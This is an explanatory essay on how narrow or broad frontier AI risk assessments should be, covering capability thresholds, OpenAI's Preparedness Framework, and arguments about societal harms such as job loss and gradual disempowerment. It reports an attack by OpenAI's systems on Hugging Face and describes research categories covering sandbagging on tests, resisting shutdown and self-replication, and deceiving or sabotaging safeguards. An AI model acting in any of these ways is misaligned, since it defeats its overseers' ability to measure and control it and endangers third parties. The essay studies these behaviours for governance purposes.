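# Narrow and Broad Scope in Frontier AI Risk Assessments

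## What frontier AI risk assessments cover and how a threshold works

A frontier AI risk assessment is a study of the serious harm that a frontier model could cause. It informs the decision whether to keep training the model, release it, or hold it back until safeguards are ready. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the group changes with every new generation.

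Some assessments cover only a few dangerous capabilities, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Others also cover effects on society, such as manipulation of public opinion, dependence on chatbots or job loss. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether an assessment stays useful as it widens. A broader assessment includes more of what could go wrong, but each harm needs a way to measure it and a decision that depends on the result, and it is not obvious that every harm can have both.

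### Who assesses, and when

Developers do most of the risk assessments, since they have the models first and decide whether to release them. Most leading developers publish a framework that sets out which risks they test for and how they will respond to the results.

Governments test models as well. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Its text was still not public the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

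Outside evaluators have recently gained more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for danger, had begun to receive nearly the same access as Anthropic's own employees. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. How much they can see is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

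A risk assessment can take place before training, during training, before release or after release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo objects that a model can do damage inside the company long before then, and that much of the risk lies in the company's own monitoring and procedures. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than any final test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

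### The Seoul commitments

The idea of tying risk thresholds to planned responses dates from 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if those mitigations were not in place. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such frameworks late that year.

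The practice spread after 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

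The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close a model was to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could define a threshold by model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which the model is used. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added a condition for all thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The commitments are voluntary. The signatories also promised to prioritise research on societal risks, but did not promise to set thresholds for them.

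METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, nine of which included capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### Three dimensions of breadth

Calling an assessment "broad" can mean three different things.

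The scope of a risk assessment depends partly on which risks it lists. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common entries in the frameworks that METR surveyed, while Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI set no thresholds for manipulation.

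An assessment's breadth also depends on whether it examines the model, the product built on it, or society. A model that is harmless when it only answers questions may cause harm when it can browse the web and run code. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models, not of whole systems. Its signatories still accept that an assessment should include, as far as they can foresee, the surrounding system, other software that customers may integrate the model into, and the computing power available when it runs. A broader assessment can also consider how many people use the product and how well hospitals, banks or election offices would cope with an attack.

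The remaining dimension is how small or slow a harm can be and still count. Frameworks give priority to harms on the scale of tens of billions of dollars, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The United Kingdom's risk register, which the Forum cites for comparison, reserves the word "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or damage in the tens of billions of pounds. The figures in OpenAI's newer document are far lower: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident. That is a widening by severity. (OpenAI's wording is "including", so the figures are not strictly a floor, but its definition contains no others.)

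The "single incident" condition matters as much as the numbers because it excludes harm that builds up over years across millions of users. If an assessor drops it, the assessment covers a longer time span, and gradual loss of work or growing dependence on chatbots can count.

An assessment can be broad on one of these dimensions and narrow on the others. For instance, a developer might add election interference to its list of risks but still test only the model and count only sudden, very large harms.

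### From risk scenario to decision

Most published thresholds follow roughly the same sequence of steps. An invented case shows how they fit together; all its numbers are made up.

A developer begins with a risk scenario, which describes how the model's behaviour could lead to a particular harm. Suppose a small criminal group whose members can program but are not expert hackers wants to break into a city's water utility and shut down the pumps. Security specialists divide the attack into stages: finding an unknown flaw in the utility's software, writing code that exploits it, moving through the network unnoticed, and taking over the pump controls. They conclude that such groups currently fail at the first two stages, so the developer should test the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws.

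The developer then runs the capability evaluation. It builds 40 replicas of utility networks, gives the model hacking tools, a fixed budget and no human help, and counts the networks in which the model reaches the pump controls. Testers switch off the model's refusals and try hard to get its best performance, because a weaker effort would understate what a determined attacker could get from it. Even a good test can understate a model's capability, and OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

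Before running the test, the developer set an alert threshold of 8 networks out of 40. The model breaks into 11, which triggers two steps the developer had specified in advance: starting work on safeguards and running a slower, more expensive study. The result doesn't establish that the model is too dangerous to release, because the replica networks are simpler than those of real utilities and the model worked without a criminal directing it.

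For that study the developer recruits 40 teams of ordinary programmers and has each attack a well-defended replica. Twenty teams may use the model, and the other twenty have search engines and existing tools. Ten of the teams with the model succeed (50%), compared with one of the teams without it (5%). The model's uplift, which is the improvement in a person's chance of success compared with other available tools, is 45 percentage points. The developer had set its capability threshold at an uplift of 30 points, so the model has crossed it.

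Crossing the capability threshold triggers specified safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse requests for attack code, monitors accounts for signs of an intrusion campaign, and tightens security around the model's weights (the files that would let a thief run it). Then it repeats the trial with twenty new teams and the safeguards on. If two teams succeed, the uplift has fallen to 5 points, below the developer's release limit of 10, and the developer releases the model. If six succeed, the uplift is still 25 points, and the developer holds the model back or restricts it to vetted customers. With only twenty teams, each one shifts the result by 5 points, so the decision depends on how a few teams perform. Real studies have the same problem whenever trials are expensive.

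In published frameworks, developers usually describe the capability threshold in words and use numbers only for the tests that come before it. OpenAI, for example, sets performance levels in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It then brings in expert testers, considers other evidence, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that in 2026 its model Astra became the first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

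### Why most thresholds measure capability and not risk

The 30-point limit in the invented case applies to what the model enables people to do. A risk threshold would limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it could allow at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills more than 50 people.

To apply such a limit, the developer needs more than the trial's result. Suppose that four groups a year would attempt the attack with the unprotected model, that half would succeed, and that one success in a hundred would kill more than 50 people. The expected number of attacks that deadly is 4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If forty groups would try, it is one every five years. The trial measured only the success rate of 0.5. The number of groups and the share of successes that would kill more than 50 people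 are guesses about criminals and water systems, and an error in either changes the answer proportionally.

Aviation regulators can set limits of this kind because they have long records of flights and failures. Frontier AI has no comparable history, and Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this as the main reason capability thresholds are widely used. The Forum also discusses thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, since a small model can have a harmful ability that a larger one lacks. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Forum concedes that they can fail to account for how people will use a system after release.

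Uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Amazon and Microsoft compare theirs with whatever is publicly available now, and Meta's comparison includes other companies' frontier models. In the water utility example, three models released in succession might raise the teams' success rate from 5% to 15%, then 25%, then 35%. Each adds 10 points over the tools available just before its release, well under the limit of 30, but the third reaches the limit if it is compared with the original 5%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". A fixed comparison prevents it, but may require a developer to hold back a model that adds little to what rivals already sell.

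### Four tests of an actionable threshold

A threshold is actionable when someone measures a quantity, has set a level for it in advance, and has named the action to take when the quantity crosses that level. Four questions are enough to compare any framework, narrow or broad, against this standard.

1. *Does anyone measure a quantity?* A score, a success rate or a count of incidents will do. A promise to act on "severe" risk will not, because two honest assessors can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the moment has come. This failure is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it covered less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

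2. *Did the assessor fix the level in advance?* A level chosen after the results are in can always be chosen to fit them. Frameworks also change often: METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's between September 2023 and version 3.4, two of them from April 2026 alone. The level that counts is the one in force when the test took place.

3. *Is there a named action?* "Further consideration" is too vague, since nobody could show that it had not happened. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, advise developers to list the possible decisions beforehand, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, withholding release or stopping development. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

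4. *Has a model, or a measured harm, crossed the level, and did the action follow?* If nothing has crossed it, the threshold has not failed, but nobody knows whether it would hold under commercial pressure. If something has, the evidence must show that the developer or government did what it had said it would. That evidence usually sits inside the organisation that made the promise, which is why it matters how much outside evaluators can see. Where the framework itself is secret, as the White House's was in September 2026, outsiders cannot answer any of the four questions.

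## The case for keeping assessments to model capabilities

One view is that developers should assess a short list of dangerous model capabilities and deal with all other harms by other means. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out this view in detail, and the Frontier Model Forum's reports defend it. Neither organisation dismisses the other harms, but both argue that a threshold that can stop a release is a drastic measure suited only to risks with particular features.

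OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assumes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than the one in the document OpenAI later wrote to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

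### Five criteria for a tracked category

OpenAI calls the capabilities it watches most closely "tracked categories". It tests for them before each major release and prepares safeguards for the day a model crosses a threshold. A capability belongs in this group only if its risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI partly took from Meta's framework:

1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
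2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* At least one plausible path ends in harm as large as the definition requires.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools and no frontier AI. An outcome also counts as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
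5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible measure could then avert it.

Automated cyberattack is one of OpenAI's tracked categories. Large-scale job loss is on neither of the capability lists in OpenAI's framework, so the verdicts on it below come from applying the framework's wording to a new case.

| Criterion | Automated cyberattack | Large-scale job loss |
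|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A model finds unknown flaws in industrial software and attackers exploit them. | Yes. Employers use models in place of staff. |
| Measurable | Yes. Testers can count the protected systems a model breaks into. | Doubtful. Testers can count the tasks a model completes, but not the people an employer will dismiss. |
| Severe | Yes. An attack could shut down power or hospitals across a country. | Yes, if lost wages count as economic damage. |
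| Net new | Yes, for small groups and at this scale. | Probably. Earlier machines displaced workers, but in fewer occupations at once. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Services fail at once. | No. Losses build up over months or years, and governments can respond. |

Of the criteria, cyberattack comes closest to failing "net new", since criminals and states were breaking into networks long before language models existed. It passes because OpenAI counts changes in who can attack and at what cost. If a model lets a small gang carry out an attack that previously took a state intelligence agency, the outcome counts as new even if the type of attack is familiar.

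Job loss could be large enough. If two million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year and stayed out of work for two years, they would lose $240 billion in wages. (An economist might count much less damage, because part of that money would reappear as profits or lower prices.)

Job loss does not meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. The criterion applies to the total harm, which is severe but grows one dismissal at a time, even though each dismissed worker feels the loss at once and some in their late fifties will never find a comparable job. Employment figures would show the trend well before the total reached hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments could respond by extending unemployment benefits or paying for retraining. Job loss might meet the criterion if employers replaced millions of people within a few weeks.

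The difficulty of measuring job loss is a weaker reason to exclude it from assessments. If a test shows that a model can do 80% of an accountant's tasks, the accountant's employer might cut staff, or keep them all and take on more clients, depending on wages, employment law and demand. The test result is only loosely related to the potential for job loss.

OpenAI's choices show how much the criteria leave to judgement. It tracks AI self-improvement as a category, although a model that speeds up AI research doesn't directly injure anyone. OpenAI reasons that a sudden acceleration could create new dangers faster than its staff could identify and control them. That path to severe harm is at least as indirect as the path from automation to poverty. The two cases differ mainly in speed and the chance of recovery.

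### What a short list makes possible

The most practical argument is that a developer can test for these harms before releasing a model. OpenAI, for example, divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and tests whether a model gives useful information at each one, including help with laboratory problems. It also checks whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online. By contrast, a test of job loss would need thousands of employers to adopt the model first.

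Early testing also matters more for harms that happen quickly. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier framework: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. The Forum notes that fast harms usually come without adequate warning, so a developer may have no time to react. With a slow harm, a test before release is only one of several chances to notice the problem.

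A second advantage of assessing only capabilities is that assessors can trace a result to one model by comparing people who have access to it with people who do not. They cannot do this with employment figures, because employers buy models from several companies, and interest rates and trade also affect hiring. A developer therefore could not work out which dismissals its next model would cause, and if it held the model back, employers could buy a rival's.

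The link to a single model is looser than this suggests, even for weapons, because rivals catch up. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts this reasoning but wants OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival did wrong.

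The developer also controls the remedy. If a model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, the company must tighten security around the model and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. At Critical, the upper threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can take all these steps without anyone's permission, whereas legislatures control unemployment insurance and labour law. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists "workforce and economic transition" under a different heading from safety. The company gave a similar reason when it removed persuasion from the framework.

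This argument is easy to overstate. A developer decides when to sell a model, to whom and at what price, and each of those choices affects how fast employers adopt it. But the developer cannot repair the damage alone, and delaying the model would also withhold it from people it would help.

A narrower scope also saves expert time. OpenAI supplements its automated tests with slower studies that can include laboratory work and outside specialists. Each new category needs its own account of how the harm would happen, its own tests and its own safeguards, and someone has to keep them all current as releases become more frequent. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sorting risks by severity lets companies allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI's list is too short, accepts the demotion of nuclear and radiological weapons because "prioritization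 is important".

The strength of the argument depends on which resource is scarce. A labour economist who studies dismissals takes no time away from a virologist who studies pathogens, but the two would compete for money, computing power and the attention of the few executives who decide on a release.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the risks on the short list, and that international law already covers some of them. Views on other AI risks vary more with culture. A company that sells one model worldwide can therefore defend a single threshold for biological weapons more easily than one for, say, acceptable political influence.

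### Can outsiders check the promises?

Supporters of a short list also say it lets outsiders see whether a company kept its commitments. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the "if-then" structure of thresholds keeps developers from spending on safeguards too early or delaying them when the danger is close. An outsider can ask whether the developer ran the test, what the result was and which safeguards followed.

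Shared thresholds would also allow comparisons between companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold for biological risk. Companies can agree on a threshold for a specific ability much more easily than on one for an effect such as weaker democracy.

Critics of OpenAI's framework doubt that its promises are precise enough to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change from the 2023 version, cites the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons as an example. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, but the framework doesn't specify whether this means 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without specifying how sure OpenAI has to be.

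In the same commentary, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI promises outside testing only when it decides a release warrants it. The 2023 version of the framework made a firmer promise of independent audits, which he says OpenAI ignored. He adds that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers and rewrite the framework whenever it likes.

These are serious faults, but most are in drafting and enforcement. OpenAI could repair the biological threshold by stating a percentage, and critics could find the gap only because the threshold describes a specific ability. A longer list would not make the company's leadership easier to hold to its word. Still, the criticism limits the argument to the claim that a narrow assessment is easier to check in principle. In 2025 OpenAI itself decided how much checking took place, and the outside assessors it admitted in November 2026 have only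 begun to change that.

### Dangerous but hard to measure

One objection to requiring that a risk be measurable is that developers will end up tracking the risks that are easiest to test, which may not be the worst ones. For example, version 2 moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the tracked group, even though few outcomes are more severe than a nuclear attack. OpenAI gave two reasons, only the first of which bears on how dangerous the capability is. Building a weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which makes the path to harm less plausible. The necessary knowledge is also classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

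OpenAI's answer is a second list, which it calls "research categories". These are capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. The 2025 list has five entries:

- *Long-range autonomy*: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- *Sandbagging*: performing worse on safety tests than in real use.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation*: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
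- *Undermining safeguards*: deceiving or sabotaging the systems meant to control the model.
- *Nuclear and radiological*: helping someone to create a nuclear or radiological threat.

For each of them, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where it can. Its safety advisers review the results and may recommend changes to the framework, such as moving a risk to the tracked list. On this account, difficulty in measuring a risk is a reason to delay setting a threshold, not to dismiss the risk.

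Mowshowitz replies that a risk is no smaller just because nobody can measure it yet. He wants OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for the research categories now and judge models against them qualitatively until tests exist. Staff would treat a model as High if they suspected it had reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new list but finds it unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure those capabilities.

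The research categories have no thresholds that would trigger action, but they have some effect on the thresholds that exist. If OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging, its "potential" responses are to find a test method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Its potential response to long-range autonomy, if the model reaches High in a tracked category, is a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own.

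OpenAI's second list, for research, also omits societal effects that it could include. All five entries concern weapons or a model's own misbehaviour. Yet the definition requires only that a capability could cause or contribute to severe harm, and the ability to replace workers across many occupations seems to fit. OpenAI could have listed this ability without first solving the measurement problem, so its absence looks like a choice about scope rather than a consequence of the five criteria.

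A short list of risks also does not have to be limited to those that are measurable. Measurability is not one of the Frontier Model Forum's four features. The Forum asks for a credible path to extreme harm and accepts that, without historical data, estimates will often rest on expert opinion. A developer could adopt that test, keep its list short and still include a catastrophic risk that it can assess only roughly.

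### Risks that nobody has identified

A list of named capabilities cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet recognised, and to add them to the list as they emerged.

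Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the category for unknown risks. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework after such a risk becomes known, when the old category was meant to take these risks seriously before anyone had identified them. More generally, Mowshowitz thinks listing threats one by one can work while people can foresee what a model might do, but expects it to fail once models are more capable than the people writing the list, because such a model may find a route to harm that none of them considered.

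*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the opposite view of the deletion: the category "never made sense", and OpenAI had ignored it anyway.

Both positions have some merit. A risk that nobody has identified cannot be measured, so it cannot have an actionable threshold of its own. But a company can promise to search for new risks and publish the findings every six months, and outsiders can check whether it did. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already study how people use released models and consult experts from fields outside the current list. They can then use the Forum's four features to decide whether a new risk belongs in the framework. When OpenAI removed the category, it gave up a commitment that it could have made checkable.

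Some of the uncertainty is about how strong a known capability is. Since OpenAI regards its test results as lower bounds, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company should add a safety buffer, an estimate of how much better the model might do with improved methods, and act on the higher figure. A buffer offers some protection against surprises within cybersecurity or biology, but none against a kind of harm that is missing from the list.

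After its systems attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. The company said it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

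That supports Mowshowitz's warning up to a point. OpenAI had decided in advance where the danger was greatest, and its monitoring had gaps elsewhere. But cyberattack was already a tracked category, so OpenAI had anticipated this kind of harm. The changes it announced also focus on the model: stricter isolation from the internet, wider monitoring and more evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI extended its assessment to earlier stages of development but not to effects on society.

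### One failed criterion is enough

A risk must meet all five criteria, so failing any one of them keeps it off the tracked list. Rules of this form tend to wrongly exclude risks more often than they wrongly include them. If an assessor judges each criterion correctly nine times out of ten, with independent errors, a risk that truly meets all five will pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the assessor will wrongly exclude it 41% of the time. A risk that fails only one criterion will pass only if the assessor is wrong about that one and right about the other four, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%.

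Each added requirement makes assessors more likely to wrongly exclude a risk. The figures are invented, however, and real errors would not be independent, since an assessor who misunderstands a risk may misjudge it on several criteria.

Whether that is a defect depends on how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly including a risk wastes experts' time and may delay a useful model, while wrongly excluding one leaves a possible catastrophe without a threshold. For the very worst outcomes, wrongly excluding a risk seems more harmful, which is a reason to include extremely severe risks even if they can't be measured well.

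OpenAI can reply that it does not neglect the risks its framework excludes. It periodically reviews its list of tracked risks, and it deals with others through its usage rules, misuse investigations and public policy work. The Forum likewise says that many developers have general risk policies alongside their frontier frameworks. This fairly answers the charge that developers ignore such risks, but it does not identify a level of harm at which OpenAI has promised to withhold a model.

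The criterion that excludes job loss may be the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz agrees that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out, but objects that some harms, including persuasion, could weaken people's will to reverse them. Job loss raises a simpler problem, because OpenAI's wording refers to "feasible measures to remediate", and a measure can be feasible without anyone taking it. Governments know how to pay for retraining and unemployment benefits, but a developer that excludes job loss on this ground is relying on them to do so.

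## The case for including societal and systemic effects

Critics of the short list think it leaves too much for others to deal with. They make four independent arguments: that harm depends on how and where people use a model, that small harms can build up without a catastrophe, that people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions, and that choosing which risks to count is a political decision.

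### The same model in different settings

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying the context in which it is used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email might tell an employee that a project is due today and ask her to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

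They find the same pattern in more dangerous areas. Most questions that a bioterrorist would put to a model concern ordinary laboratory work, and a model certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise accurate news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context. (Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading content on social media far more effective than false content, 50 times more so in raising vaccine hesitancy.)

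Engineers in older industries already assess machines in the settings where they are used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models, by contrast, usually deals with dangers that aren't specific to any one application.

If setting matters this much, an assessor has to look beyond the model to the product, its users and the defences around their targets. Narayanan and Kapoor ask assessors to estimate marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to that of existing models and other tools, after allowing for defences such as email filters. They also want to change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Testers would look for new things attackers can do, so that defenders have time to prepare. They want outsiders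 to lead this work, because a developer that built the most powerful attack it could might discover a danger it had no way to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose no threshold, and they consider the training compute limit that policymakers had converged on rather arbitrary. They think red teaming cannot settle whether people can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". They admit that their view makes the question of responsibility "extremely messy".

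Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children in any setting. They were writing mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to models that cheat on their tasks. When OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, there was no criminal user whose purpose the model had failed to detect.

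Capability frameworks also take some of the societal context into account. A trial like the hypothetical one at the water utility includes human attackers and a defended network, and a developer that sells only to vetted customers is using information that the model doesn't have. But the trial doesn't measure how well a real city would cope without water.

### A thousand deaths and no incident

A framework can also miss a large total because it counts only large incidents. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and that each year one in a million of them dies after following a chatbot's bad medical advice. That is 1,000 deaths a year. OpenAI's newer framework counts more than 50 deaths from a single incident, and California's law also has a floor of 50. Each of these deaths is a separate incident, so none would reach the floor, even if the death rate rose tenfold.

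Testing before release would probably miss the problem as well. A developer that followed 10,000 test users for a year would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one death, and would need to follow about three million for a 95% chance. After release there are enough users, but the cause is harder to establish. If 100,000 of the billion would have died of similar mistakes anyway, the extra deaths would be a rise of only 1%, which normal variation from year to year could hide.

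These numbers are invented and leave out any benefit. If the same chatbots also saved 1,500 lives a year by persuading people to see a doctor in time, withdrawing them would cause a net 500 more deaths a year. An assessor would have to count lives saved as well as lives lost, which isn't necessary for a bioweapon.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

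### Harms that make each other worse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how smaller disruptions could interact and weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this "accumulative" existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover, and most writing about it imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Interacting disruptions are more dangerous than separate harms that only add up, because one disruption can make the next more likely.

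Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments closely monitor their citizens. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news turn on each other, and governments busy with unrest at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

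A cyberattack sets off this collapse, and the narrow frameworks already track cyberattacks. A developer that prevented the attack would have prevented this version of the catastrophe. But people who assess cyberattacks still have a reason to study society, because the same attack does far more damage to a country that is already in trouble. An estimate of severity based on today's institutions could be much too low ten years later.

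Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as a thought experiment and attaches no probability to it. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid global effects of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is mixed evidence, though, because it spread disruption everywhere within weeks but most economies then recovered.

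In a second article, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to the first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023. The framework defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it. She objects that that definition leaves out harm that several models cause together and harm that a model causes indirectly.

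Several models could be dangerous together even if each one falls below a developer's risk threshold. Suppose an attack has two stages and the threshold is a 30% success rate. The developer's model A succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while a rival's model B has the reverse success rates. Either model alone completes the attack in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of attempts, but an attacker who uses A for the first stage and B for the second succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Developers could deal with this without widening their list of risks by letting their testers use rivals' models alongside their own.

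Indirect harm is much harder to test for. Kasirzadeh's examples include an arms race that starts because new models exist, and misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. She suggests software that simulates how models interact and traces long chains of cause and effect. But she warns against relying on it as the only safeguard, and she isn't sure the tracing is feasible.

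For accumulating harms in general, she asks for a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. These bodies would need "clear thresholds" for when combined disruptions become dangerous. She lists what could inform the thresholds, including historical trends and expert opinion, but leaves setting them to other work. She is also wary of the numbers already in use, because nobody has justified a floor of, say, 100,000 deaths rather than 10,000, and a company could argue for the higher figure to have its model classed as less risky.

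### Losing influence by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

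AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. As wages shrink, ordinary people control a smaller share of spending. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its voters, as is often the case in states that live on oil revenue, so people could still vote but with less and less effect.

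Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing them out would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once supported the state through their taxes would depend on it for their income, giving it power over them when it needed them least. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they read.

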